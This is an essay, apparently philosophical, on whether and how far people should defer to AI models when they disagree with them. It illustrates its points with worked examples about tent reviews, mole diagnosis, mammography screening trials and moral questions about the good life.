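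The equation fails if Omar hasn't read all the testimony. If he has read only five of the forty reviews, he can learn something about the other thirty-five from the model's answer. This is usually the case, since nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of a model's training text. Similarly, a buyer can learn of a shortage from a market price, even though the price reflects only other people's decisions. So even if Farrell and colleagues are entirely right about what models are, people could still learn a lot from models.

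The equation can also fail when Omar has read every review, if the model draws conclusions that the reviewers didn't. Suppose everyone who reported a leak bought the tent before 2024, and two later buyers mention that the manufacturer has changed the tape on the seams. Omar read all this but missed the pattern. If the model points it out, he should become more confident, even though the information was already in the reviews. The equation would hold for an ideal reader who had already drawn every conclusion the reviews support.

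An answer can be informative even if it comes from evidence one already had. Ben's answer of $45 gave Ana a reason to doubt her arithmetic, although they had both seen the same bill. The double-counting argument therefore works only if the model relays people's verdicts without working anything out from them.

Whether a model only aggregates what people have written can depend on how it answers. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that a model that answers immediately is usually repeating an answer from sources such as Wikipedia. If it writes out its reasoning first, the steps probably affect the answer. The post uses GPT-3.5 as an example, and newer models reason at much greater length. Counting the same evidence twice is therefore most likely when a model immediately answers a question that many people have already answered in writing.

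### Why a model is a poor opinion poll

If Omar hasn't read the reviews, he might treat the model's answer as a poll of the tent's owners. But reviewers select themselves, unlike the people in a good poll. Suppose 1,000 people bought the tent and it leaked for 100 of them. Half of those 100 post a review, but only 5% of the other 900 do. That makes 50 reviews that report a leak and 45 that don't, so most reviewers will say the tent leaks even though it kept 90% of its buyers dry.

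Post-training then shifts the balance towards answers that raters prefer. A model that matches the writers in its training text might favour one side of a question 60% of the time. If post-training multiplies those odds by 4, the model will favour that side 86% of the time. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that developers can have good reasons to reduce the range of a model's outputs, such as making it more accurate or less toxic. But training that makes a model better at answering factual questions may make it worse at representing the range of people's opinions.

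Even if a model has learned how opinion divides, a single reply doesn't show this. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested three open models on questions from the World Values Survey. They had each model answer as a typical member of a group, and separately estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. On 37% of the questions, the model's most likely answer differed from the one it estimated to be most popular.

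The probabilities behind the models' answers were also more concentrated than people's opinions. On a measure of spread that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, these probabilities scored between 0.17 and 0.51, and people's opinions scored 0.766. The models' percentage estimates were slightly too spread out, at 0.83 to 0.87, but matched people's opinions better overall. Asking a model for percentages is therefore a better way to learn what a group thinks than using the probabilities behind its answers.

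A model's estimates can closely match a group's answers by accident. When the researchers named no group, one model's percentages matched Mongolians' answers better than those from all but one of the other 65 countries and regions, although it had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options, and the model's estimates were also fairly even.

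### Whose opinions models reflect

A study by da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, suggests that models reproduce average opinion much better than they reproduce differences between groups. The researchers used survey questions on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by characteristics such as country, age, sex and education, and had models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answer as members of each group.

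The median score for accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but giving every group the same average answer would have been at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests. The researchers also checked whether the groups that differed most in the survey differed most in the models' answers. The median score for this was 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 43 of 52 tests of unmodified models, the groups' answers were too similar. In the other nine, they differed too much, and usually the wrong groups differed.

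A model's answers don't simply represent the views of one part of society either. Da Silva and colleagues describe earlier research that found a bias towards dominant viewpoints, but also a 2025 study by Boelaert and colleagues in which the groups that models favoured varied arbitrarily with the model and the topic. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which models' survey answers depended strongly on the order and labelling of the options. If a model changes its answer only because the options were reordered or relabelled, the change doesn't reflect anyone's opinion.

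The same paper also cites simulations in which models predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. Models have learned a lot about public opinion, but their own answers are not a sample of it. If Omar thinks most people can be trusted and a model gives the opposite answer, he can't infer that most people disagree with him, or even that any particular group does.

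### How far the answers narrow

A person who reads widely comes across unusual claims as well as common ones. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how much of this variety models preserve. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, broke the responses into 70 million claims, and grouped together claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated:

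diversity = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, it scores about 1.8.

In most model families, answers had become more diverse over three years, but every system's answers were still less diverse than the pages from an ordinary Google search. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Giving models search results increased diversity, though more for some countries than for others. On country-specific topics, what the models had learned in training reflected English Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language.

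The researchers counted claims whether or not they were true, so web pages may have scored higher on diversity partly because they contained more errors. A model that stopped repeating a myth would also score lower. But if Omar asks a model instead of reading the reviews himself, he may miss something useful, such as the one review by someone who used the tent in the kind of storm he expects.

*Narrowing the Horizon* discusses a longer-term risk called knowledge collapse, in which the range of information available to people shrinks. Double counting could make this worse. If people publish what a model wrote and developers train the next model on it, the original testimony appears again as though new witnesses had confirmed it.

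### A result that no source contained

If models only relayed what people had written, they could not settle a question that nobody had settled before. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry that most experts believed.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled the grid to do slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he thought the number of pairs could never exceed n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed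 that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The natural way to extend his method is to take larger and larger numbers from one richer number system. Sawin explains that this gives no real improvement, so mathematicians had little reason to continue. The model instead limited the size of the numbers and used an endless sequence of increasingly complex number systems.

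*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified proof and the mathematicians' thoughts on it. Most experts had believed the conjecture, so a poll of them would have given the wrong answer, and the model's disproof can't have been a summary of their opinions.

One could reply that the model was still combining other people's ideas. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine authors, notes that many of the ideas were already in the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related work. She thinks a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof.

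Thomas Bloom explains why no mathematician had already disproved what Erdős believed. One would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish the proof. Arul Shankar gives the model more credit and thinks the result shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". He observes that the model spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample.

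The reply would also count against mathematicians, who combine ideas from the literature too. If combining ideas were mere aggregation, Wood's imagined group of experts would also be aggregators, yet nobody would conclude that they couldn't be anyone's peers. The result is compatible with the broader view of Farrell and colleagues, who expect models to help people find "unprecedented connections", but it refutes the claim that models can only relay other people's verdicts.

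The proof doesn't show how often models do more than aggregate what people have written. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and Wood points out that one success leaves out all the times AI has produced a false proof. Mathematicians could also check this proof themselves. A one-line answer about a tent gives Omar no comparable evidence that the model did more than repeat the reviews.

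### Whether an aggregate can be a peer

Even a model that only aggregated opinions might be someone's peer, because groups such as juries and companies can be peers. They hold views and can disagree with each other. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen, in *Group Disagreement*, treat a group's belief as the output of a rule applied to its members' beliefs. Suppose two members of a three-person committee think a bridge is safe and the chair thinks it isn't. If the committee decides by majority vote, it believes the bridge is safe, but if the chair decides, it believes the bridge isn't. Two committees can therefore disagree even though their members hold the same opinions.

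For Skipper and Steglich-Petersen, groups are peers if they are equally reliable. They measure reliability by averaging the chance that a group believes a claim if it is true and the chance that it doesn't believe it if it is false. They give these examples, in which members judge independently:

| How the group decides | Members' reliability | Group's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75%, 75%, 75% | 84% |
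| One member decides | 84%, 50%, 50% | 84% |
| Unanimous vote | 75%, 75%, 75% | 70% |

The group that votes by majority is the peer of the group with a single decision-maker, although no member of one is the peer of any member of the other. The majority-voting group is also more reliable than any of its members. An aggregate can therefore be a person's peer, or even their superior, without adding any judgment of its own.

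When two such groups disagree, Skipper and Steglich-Petersen think the groups should pool their members and apply whatever rule would make the combined group most reliable. This rule weights each member in proportion to log(r / (1 − r)), where *r* is the member's reliability, so someone who is 97% reliable counts for about 8.6 times as much as someone who is 60% reliable. Suppose all members are equally reliable, and one group of 100 accepts a claim unanimously while another group of 100 rejects it by 51 to 49. Under this rule, both groups should accept the claim, because 149 of the 200 people do.

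Their examples involve separate groups, but pooling also shows how to avoid double counting when groups overlap. Suppose Omar has asked five campers whether the tent leaks. Each is 75% reliable and independent of the others. Three say it stays dry and two say it leaks, so if he has no other evidence, he should be 75% confident that it stays dry. A model has learned from the same five campers and four others, three of whom say it leaks. It answers that the tent leaks, by five votes to four. If Omar adds the model's nine votes to his own five, he gets a tie at seven each, which leaves him 50% confident. If he counts each camper once, the vote is five to four for a leak, and he should be 75% confident that the tent leaks.

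Real models resemble these groups in some ways. Their output depends on many people's judgments and on how developers combine them, so two companies could train models on the same text and get opposite answers. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen allow a group's rule to be implicit in its practice, so the writers need not have agreed to one.

But most of the writers never considered the user's question, so they have no votes to count. Omar could pool the campers' opinions only because he knew what each camper thought and how reliable each was. A model's user usually knows neither about the writers, and its "yes" could reflect near-unanimity or a bare majority. The table also assumes that members judge independently, but the writers may have copied one another.

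The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is the hardest case to treat as a group belief. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen allow a group to believe something that few or none of its members believe, but they admit that some rules for deciding what a group believes would be odd, such as a rule that it believes a claim only if every member rejects it. Applying a rule to accept the experts' view on most questions but reject it here because of a proof would amount to reasoning about the conjecture.

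A jury also differs from a model in that jurors can hear an objection and change their minds. A model may change its answer when Omar objects, but the people whose writing it learned from never hear him. DuVall argues that a model can't contribute to a group's shared understanding, because it can't recognise that it depends on others. That may exclude it from some kinds of joint inquiry, but it doesn't affect how often it is right about tents. If Omar hasn't already taken the same reviewers' opinions into account, the model can be his peer in Elga's sense even if it only aggregates.

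## How to respond to a model that is a better or worse judge

A person and a model are seldom equally good judges of a question. Suppose Nadia, a family doctor, examines moles and is right 80% of the time about whether they look cancerous. She shows a photograph of each mole to a model, which is right 90% of the time, and to a medical student, who is right 70% of the time. On moles in general, the model is her epistemic superior and the student is her epistemic inferior.

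### Elga on better and worse advisers

Elga's rule for disagreements covers superiors and inferiors as well as peers. If errors are independent, the formula Rosa used lowers Nadia's confidence from 80% to 31% when the model disagrees and to 63% when the student disagrees. She should still prefer her own answer to the student's, but with much less confidence, because the student disagrees with 70% of her wrong answers and only 30% of her right ones. If three such students independently disagree with her, her confidence should fall to 24%, even though she is a better judge than any of them.

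An adviser's disagreement should leave your confidence unchanged only if the adviser is right exactly as often as a coin flip. If the student were right just 40% of the time, his disagreement should raise Nadia's confidence to 86%. Elga accepts that a friend's disagreement is a reason to become more confident if the friend has been wrong about enough related political questions.

Elga also describes two kinds of complete deference. In the simpler kind, one adopts the adviser's probability as it stands. If the weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, so does the listener. This would be a mistake for someone who has secretly seeded the clouds. He should adopt the probability that the forecaster would have if she knew about the seeding:

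P(rain | the forecaster's probabilities are P′) = P′(rain | the clouds were seeded)

He would have to guess that figure for a forecaster on the radio. Nadia can tell the model that a mole has doubled in size since the spring and read its new answer, though models sometimes give too much weight to what users tell them.

Even so, Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, her listeners should conclude that she had gone mad. People can also be wrong about who is a good adviser.

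### The track-record argument for pre-emption

Other philosophers think people should defer completely to anyone they recognise as an authority. The best-known is Linda Zagzebski, who holds that an authority's verdict should pre-empt a person's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being added to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces the main argument for this view to Zagzebski and Joseph Raz, and applies it to AI. The argument is that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its verdict every time. Nadia will be right about 90 moles in 100 if she always adopts the model's answer. If she keeps her own answer on 20 of them, chosen at random, she will be right about only 88.

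Pre-emption, applied to AI, means letting a reliable system's output replace one's own reasons. Under Hauswald's revised concept of authority, a system can be an authority without believing anything. Lange finds pre-emption especially tempting for AI systems because they don't get tired, can improve faster than people and work without social or economic pressure. The last point is doubtful for language models, since companies often train them to win users' approval.

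The argument gives Nadia a good reason to adopt the model's answers, but not to forget her own. If errors are independent, her model, like Rosa's, is right 97% of the time when she would have agreed with it and 69% of the time when she would not. If she lets its verdict replace her reasons, she will be 90% confident in both cases. Her answers would be the same as if she had kept her reasons, but she would not know which patients most need another test.

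### Lange's objections and the total evidence view

Lange raises three objections to pre-emption and thinks AI makes each stronger. One is that pre-emption encourages uncritical deference. Even an excellent authority can lack something the other person knows, and a model's success may lead its users to assume that its answer already reflects everything they could add. For example, a patient may know that a mole was half its current size in the spring, but a model can't tell that from a photograph of the mole today.

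Another objection is that pre-emption can entrench bad authorities. People who trust a bad authority may never find out that it is bad if they set aside the reasons that would show this. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI because algorithms also influence what people read, and because AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn users of a mistake. The second point applies better to a program that returns only a score than to a chatbot, which can print doubts and reasons, although those reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer.

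Lange also objects that people lose their own grounds for belief. Nadia gives up reasons she understands, such as the mole's uneven border, and may get only a verdict from the model. If she later learns that the model has a fault, she has no other grounds for her belief.

A defender of pre-emption can reply that Nadia should set aside her reasons about the mole, not her reasons for trusting the model. She can keep checking the model's record, which would eventually expose a bad authority. This largely answers the worry about entrenchment, but it doesn't help with facts that the model never had.

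Lange prefers the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one weighty reason to combine with one's own. In his version, the user defers to a reliable AI system unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable. Nadia's model may have done well on adults' moles, while today's patient is a baby.
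- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, for instance on dark skin.
- **Conflicting authority:** a person or system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This view is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. When none of the conditions holds, Nadia defers and gives her own reasons no weight. Zagzebski's supporters could also accept most of the list, since a domain mismatch, a recurring error or a conflicting expert is a reason to doubt that the model is an authority on this mole. The two views differ most over novel evidence, because the model may be an excellent judge of moles and still lack information that Nadia has.

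### How much selective deference can gain

Suppose Nadia has followed a fifth of her patients' moles for years and can see how they have changed. She is right about 99% of these, while the model, which sees only today's photograph, is right about 70%. On the other moles the model is right 95% of the time. Their overall records are still 80% and 90%. If their errors are independent within each group, 100 moles will turn out roughly like this:

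| | Moles she has followed | Other moles | All moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Nadia's accuracy | 99% | 75% | 80% |
| Model's accuracy | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Disagreements | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Chance that the model is right in a disagreement | 2% | 86% | 68% |

If Nadia always defers, she will be right 90% of the time. If she keeps her own answer on the moles she has followed and defers on the rest, she will be right 95.8% of the time:

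0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 95% = 95.8%

The track-record argument leaves out this possibility because it compares only overall records. But the gain depends on Nadia knowing which moles she has followed. She can easily check this in her files, but recognizing when she had special information would be much harder if that information were a feeling that something about the patient was wrong. Suppose she keeps her own answer on all the moles she has followed, and also on some others that she mistakenly thinks she knows something special about. Each such mistake lowers her expected number of correct answers by about 0.2. After about 29 of them, she will do no better than if she had always deferred.

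The gain also depends on Nadia keeping her skill. Lange argues that the total evidence view helps with this, because experts who have to look out for exceptions stay in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of doctors who had routinely used AI in colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop. If Nadia's accuracy on the moles she has followed fell from 99% to 70%, overriding the model would gain her nothing.

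### Whether to ask a second physician

Physicians can check a diagnosis by getting a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, treat two physicians who differ over a diagnosis as epistemic peers, who can settle the matter by exchanging reasons. They argue that a physician can't have a peer disagreement with a diagnostic AI system, however accurate it is, because it doesn't give or respond to reasons. The physician can neither argue with the system nor ignore it, so she alone has to justify her decision.

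They compare the AI system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it with him. In their view, the physician in charge may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it. They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the physician may proceed if the system confirms her diagnosis but must ask another physician if it contradicts her.

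The dead colleague's diagnosis is still evidence, and strong evidence if he was usually right. Kempt and Nagel defend the rule mainly on grounds of responsibility, so it could be a good rule even if it made diagnoses somewhat less accurate. On Nadia's figures, the model is right in 19 of the 28 disagreements. Having a second physician settle them all will therefore give better results than always deferring to the model only if she is right in more than 19. This may be hard, since disputed moles are probably harder to diagnose than average. But Nadia can tell her how a mole has changed, and if she recognises the value of that information, she could do much better.

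Kempt and Nagel had in mind systems that find patterns in medical data. A language model can discuss the border of a mole and change its answer, which weakens their contrast between people and machines. But it may change its answer only because Nadia objected, so the two may end up agreeing without having settled anything.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Nadia can't tell why an opaque system agrees or disagrees with her. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement calls for another physician, so does agreement. The AI system would then save no time, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule.

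Agreement can mislead, but a second physician's time is much better spent on the cases where Nadia and the model disagree. They agree on 72 moles and are both wrong about only one of those, while in each of the 28 disagreements one of them is certainly wrong. If they tended to make the same mistakes, more of their agreements would be wrong, and it would make sense to check a sample of those as well.

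Agreement is also worthless if the physician copied the system's diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, anticipate that some physicians will look at the system's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. One remedy they suggest is a system that responds only after the physician has made her own diagnosis.

### What a clinician and an AI system can disagree about

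Many medical decisions have more than two reasonable answers, unlike the question of whether a mole is cancerous. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr Parker, prefers to give no drugs and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle which is better.

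Pozzi and colleagues distinguish several things that the two might disagree about:

- **The evidence:** the system may have only the scan, while Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable.
- **Its weight:** both may know about the earlier bleeding but count it differently.
- **The treatment:** they may agree about what is wrong and still recommend different things.
- **Values:** both may want to avoid risk, but the system's recommendation guards against another clot and Dr Parker's against a bleed.

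If the system lacks evidence, Dr Parker can supply it or allow for its absence. If the dispute is about whether a clot would be worse than a bleed, the system's record in diagnosing clots doesn't show that its answer is better, and the patient's wishes matter a great deal. Asking a second physician may not help either, because treatment may be too urgent to wait or the second physician may recommend a third option.

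Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for all such disagreements, whether deferring, overruling or asking someone else. They suggest that Dr Parker might take account of the recommendation without following it, for example by choosing a shorter course of blood thinners. This could be the best choice, but not simply because it lies between the other two, since a short course could expose the patient to a bleed and still fail to prevent a clot. The system's recommendation should move Dr Parker towards a short course only if it gives her reason to think the clot is more dangerous, or the bleeding less likely, than she had thought.

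### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised test of a person and an AI system working together on these problems is a Swedish breast screening trial that enrolled 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Half the women had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, an AI system determined whether one radiologist or two should read the scan, and helped them find suspicious areas. The system was a specialised image reader, not a language model.

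| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found more of the cancers than screening without it and raised no more false alarms. The difference in the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that AI support did not raise this rate by more than 20%. Sánchez says radiologists had 44% less reading to do, but adds that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

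These results don't show that radiologists should let the system's verdict replace their own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the system sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and all others to one. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to one. The system directed human attention to the scans that most needed it, and a radiologist still read every scan. The trial had no group in which the system worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on its judgment or made it worse.

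The results count against one reason for limiting AI's role. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that medicine looks for causes and AI finds only statistical correlations, so doctors should treat it as a useful tool, not an authority. A radiologist at a screening centre mainly has to pick out the women who need more tests, and correlations can be enough for that. The argument is stronger in the case of Dr Parker, who needs to know what a drug would do to this patient.

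### Wrongly overriding and wrongly following AI

The rule of disagreement depends on how well people settle disputes with an AI system. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with scans from about 45,600 women in the British screening programme. A Google system replaced the second of the two usual readers, and pairs of clinicians settled the disputed cases. At one of the two centres, they also reviewed cases that both readers wanted to recall for tests. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer over the next three years or so.

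The clinicians were very good at catching false alarms. Of the women without cancer, the first reader or the AI system had flagged 11.8%, and only 3.2% were still due for recall after the clinicians' review. But the clinicians also dismissed most of the early warnings. Of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, 32% had a flag before the review and only 9% did afterwards. The arrangement found about as many cancers as two human readers.

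Altogether, the clinicians overruled the AI system on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Not all of these decisions were careless. In 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check, the system was right to recall the woman but had marked the wrong place, so the mark was a bad reason to recall her. In another 24 cases it had marked only the cancer, though some of those cancers may still have looked harmless at the time.

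Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared how clinicians treated warnings from people and from AI. Two radiologists and an AI system read scans from 54,991 women, and a group discussion decided whom to recall. When only one reader had flagged a scan, the results were:

| Who flagged the scan | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
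|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI system | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |

The group recalled three times as many women because of a radiologist's flag as because of the AI system's, but found fewer than half as many cancers among them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the group gave the AI system too little weight. It may have acted on only the most suspicious of the AI system's flags, in which case recalling more of the women the system flagged would have found few extra cancers and caused many more false alarms.

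Caution about AI also has benefits. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a mistaken first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few correct AI warnings. Overall, pairs with AI as first reader were less accurate than human pairs (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

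Doctors have deferred to language models both too little and too much. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done far better on these cases by adopting its answers, as Zagzebski's view recommends. But in another trial Sánchez describes, wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so doctors may now make more avoidable mistakes by ignoring them and be misled less often by following them.

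A person can measure whether she overrides a model too often. On a yes-or-no question, overriding it raises her accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does so. Nadia could write down her own answer before she sees the model's, note why she overrode it, and compare both answers with the laboratory results. If she is right in 18 of 20 disagreements about moles she has followed, but in only 6 of 20 where she went by a feeling about the patient, she should keep overriding the model in the first kind of case and stop in the second.

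## Questions about the good life, where no track record exists

Leo is 24, practises the piano for seven hours a day and lives in a rented room. He is 80% confident that a life given to one demanding art is better than a varied, comfortable one. He asks a language model which is better, without mentioning the piano, and it picks the varied, comfortable life. No test can settle their disagreement the way a laboratory can settle Nadia's disagreement about a mole.

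Leo can check some of the points on which he and the model disagree. Surveys could show how many pianists earn a living from music and how content they are at fifty, and the model may be able to give those figures more accurately than he can. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, points out that many apparent moral disagreements are really about such facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters crime. But Leo could accept every figure the model gives him and still think that playing Bach superbly in a rented room is the better way to live.

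### Why nobody can keep score

In the interview *Are there moral experts?*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath tells Pierson and Gibert why it is hard to tell who is reliable about morality. Someone who knows no meteorology can compare two weather apps by checking their forecasts against the weather. But if a follower of Kant disagrees with a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce, people can decide which of them is more reliable only by using their own moral judgment. Pierson adds that people with poor moral judgment will therefore tend to choose experts who share their mistakes. Someone with no sense of direction, by contrast, can still notice which of his friends gets lost.

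McGrath thinks people have some evidence about whose moral judgment to trust. If Leo has often disagreed with a friend about right and wrong, and has usually come round to the friend's view after thinking it over, he has a reason to trust the friend in their next dispute. Coming round to a model's view is a weaker reason to trust the model, because models are good at persuading people whether or not they are right. And if Leo agrees with the model when he is 45, that may be because he has grown wiser or just because he has given up.

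Moral reformers can also gain a track record after their deaths. Jeremy Bentham argued that animals' suffering matters, and John Stuart Mill argued for women's rights, long before most people agreed. McGrath accepts that if utilitarians have been ahead of their time on many such issues, this counts in favour of their view. A model can't earn the same credit by condemning slavery, because much of the text it learned from already condemns it.

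All this assumes that there is a correct answer. If the better life is just the one a person prefers, neither Leo nor the model is mistaken, and neither can be more reliable than the other. But Leo says that the artist's life is better, not just that he prefers it, and he would have to give up that claim to avoid the dispute in this way.

### Judging by proxies

With no track record to check, Leo has to rely on qualities that make someone more likely to judge well. Peter Singer's criteria for a moral expert include reasoning logically, knowing the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and having time to think. McGrath objects that attentive students on an introductory ethics course would qualify, and that professors who easily meet all the criteria still contradict one another.

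Proxies are more useful for ruling people out. Leo has good reason to discount an adviser who contradicts himself, knows little about artists, stands to gain from the answer, or can't imagine wanting a life unlike his own.

Models do not do especially well on consistency. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that tested models' moral competence. Twenty-eight of them tested whether models judged similar cases alike or gave the same answer when asked again, and Snoswell and colleagues call some of the results discouraging.

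Closely related models can also disagree. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked models who a self-driving car should spare in a crash and scored their answers on a scale where 0 means no preference. Most models in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 family scored above 0.5 for sparing pedestrians over passengers, but o1-mini, from the same family, scored 0.1, the same as people. These models are old now, but Leo can test his own by asking it the question twenty times in separate conversations. If it picks comfort 12 times and art 8 times, it was right at most 12 times out of 20, whichever answer is correct. Getting the same answer every time would prove much less, since a model, like a person, can be consistently wrong.

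The model has more information than Leo about how lives turn out, because it was trained on many memoirs and biographies. This information may be skewed, since publishers seldom want the life story of a pianist who practised for ten years and never found an audience. How well models identify what information they are missing is also unclear. Only 3 of the 69 papers tested this, and nearly all of the 69 gave models scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model.

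Leo has a personal stake in the answer, because if comfort is better, he may have spent his youth badly. McGrath mentions Montaigne's advice to ask a passing stranger in such cases, and the model doesn't share Leo's stake. Its developer has an interest in pleasing users, but sycophancy can't easily explain this answer, since Leo didn't reveal his view. A subtler bias is possible, because the people who rated the model's answers during training may have preferred answers that praise comfort if they lead comfortable lives themselves.

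Breadth of sympathy matters because some moral mistakes come from failing to imagine other people's lives. A model can describe why a monk loves the monastery and why a banker would hate it. But when da Silva and colleagues had models answer surveys as members of different social groups, the answers usually varied too little from group to group. A model may therefore underestimate how differently people judge the ways of life it can describe.

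The model seems better informed than Leo and has less at stake, but it may be less consistent. People can also dispute how much each proxy should count. The philosopher Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory one accepts. A utilitarian might care most about impartial concern for everyone. Leo might say that nobody can judge a life of mastery without having mastered something, but he would be choosing a standard that strongly favors him over the model.

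### Ann and Beth

Elga thinks people can often rate each other's reliability on a moral question by looking at their answers to related ones. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are an important part of ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, as the independence principle requires, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. However clever and well informed Beth is, Ann doesn't count her as a peer on this question and needn't move halfway toward Beth's view.

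Leo could do the same with the model by asking it whether an unhappy life can be a good one, whether a masterpiece is worth composing if nobody will ever hear it, and whether it is wrong to waste a talent. If he thinks most of its answers are wrong, he can treat it as Ann treats Beth.

This seems to permit dogmatism. Most of the people Leo counts as peers about the good life will already agree with him, and the more an opponent's outlook differs from his, the less he will have to listen. Martin quotes Simpson's complaint that this is "back to front". People who share Leo's outlook may also share his blind spots, so he might learn more from someone with a different outlook. Beth can also dismiss Ann on the same grounds. If each thinks the other is usually wrong about related questions, both should become more confident when they learn that they disagree, though at least one of them is mistaken.

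Simpson would have Leo take an opponent's view as seriously as his own unless Leo has a reason to rate the opponent lower that doesn't assume his own view is right. McGrath has defended a similar view about moral questions in general. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, McGrath assumes that peers' views deserve equal weight and that we should regard anyone else as a peer on moral matters.

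King (2011) replies in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that the key premise of McGrath's argument is unsupported and probably false. Sherman argues in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that people who favour marriage and gender equality can now deny that their opponents are as likely as they are to be right. To argue the same way, Leo would need a reason to think that people who prefer comfort are especially likely to be wrong about it.

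### Common ground and disputed standards

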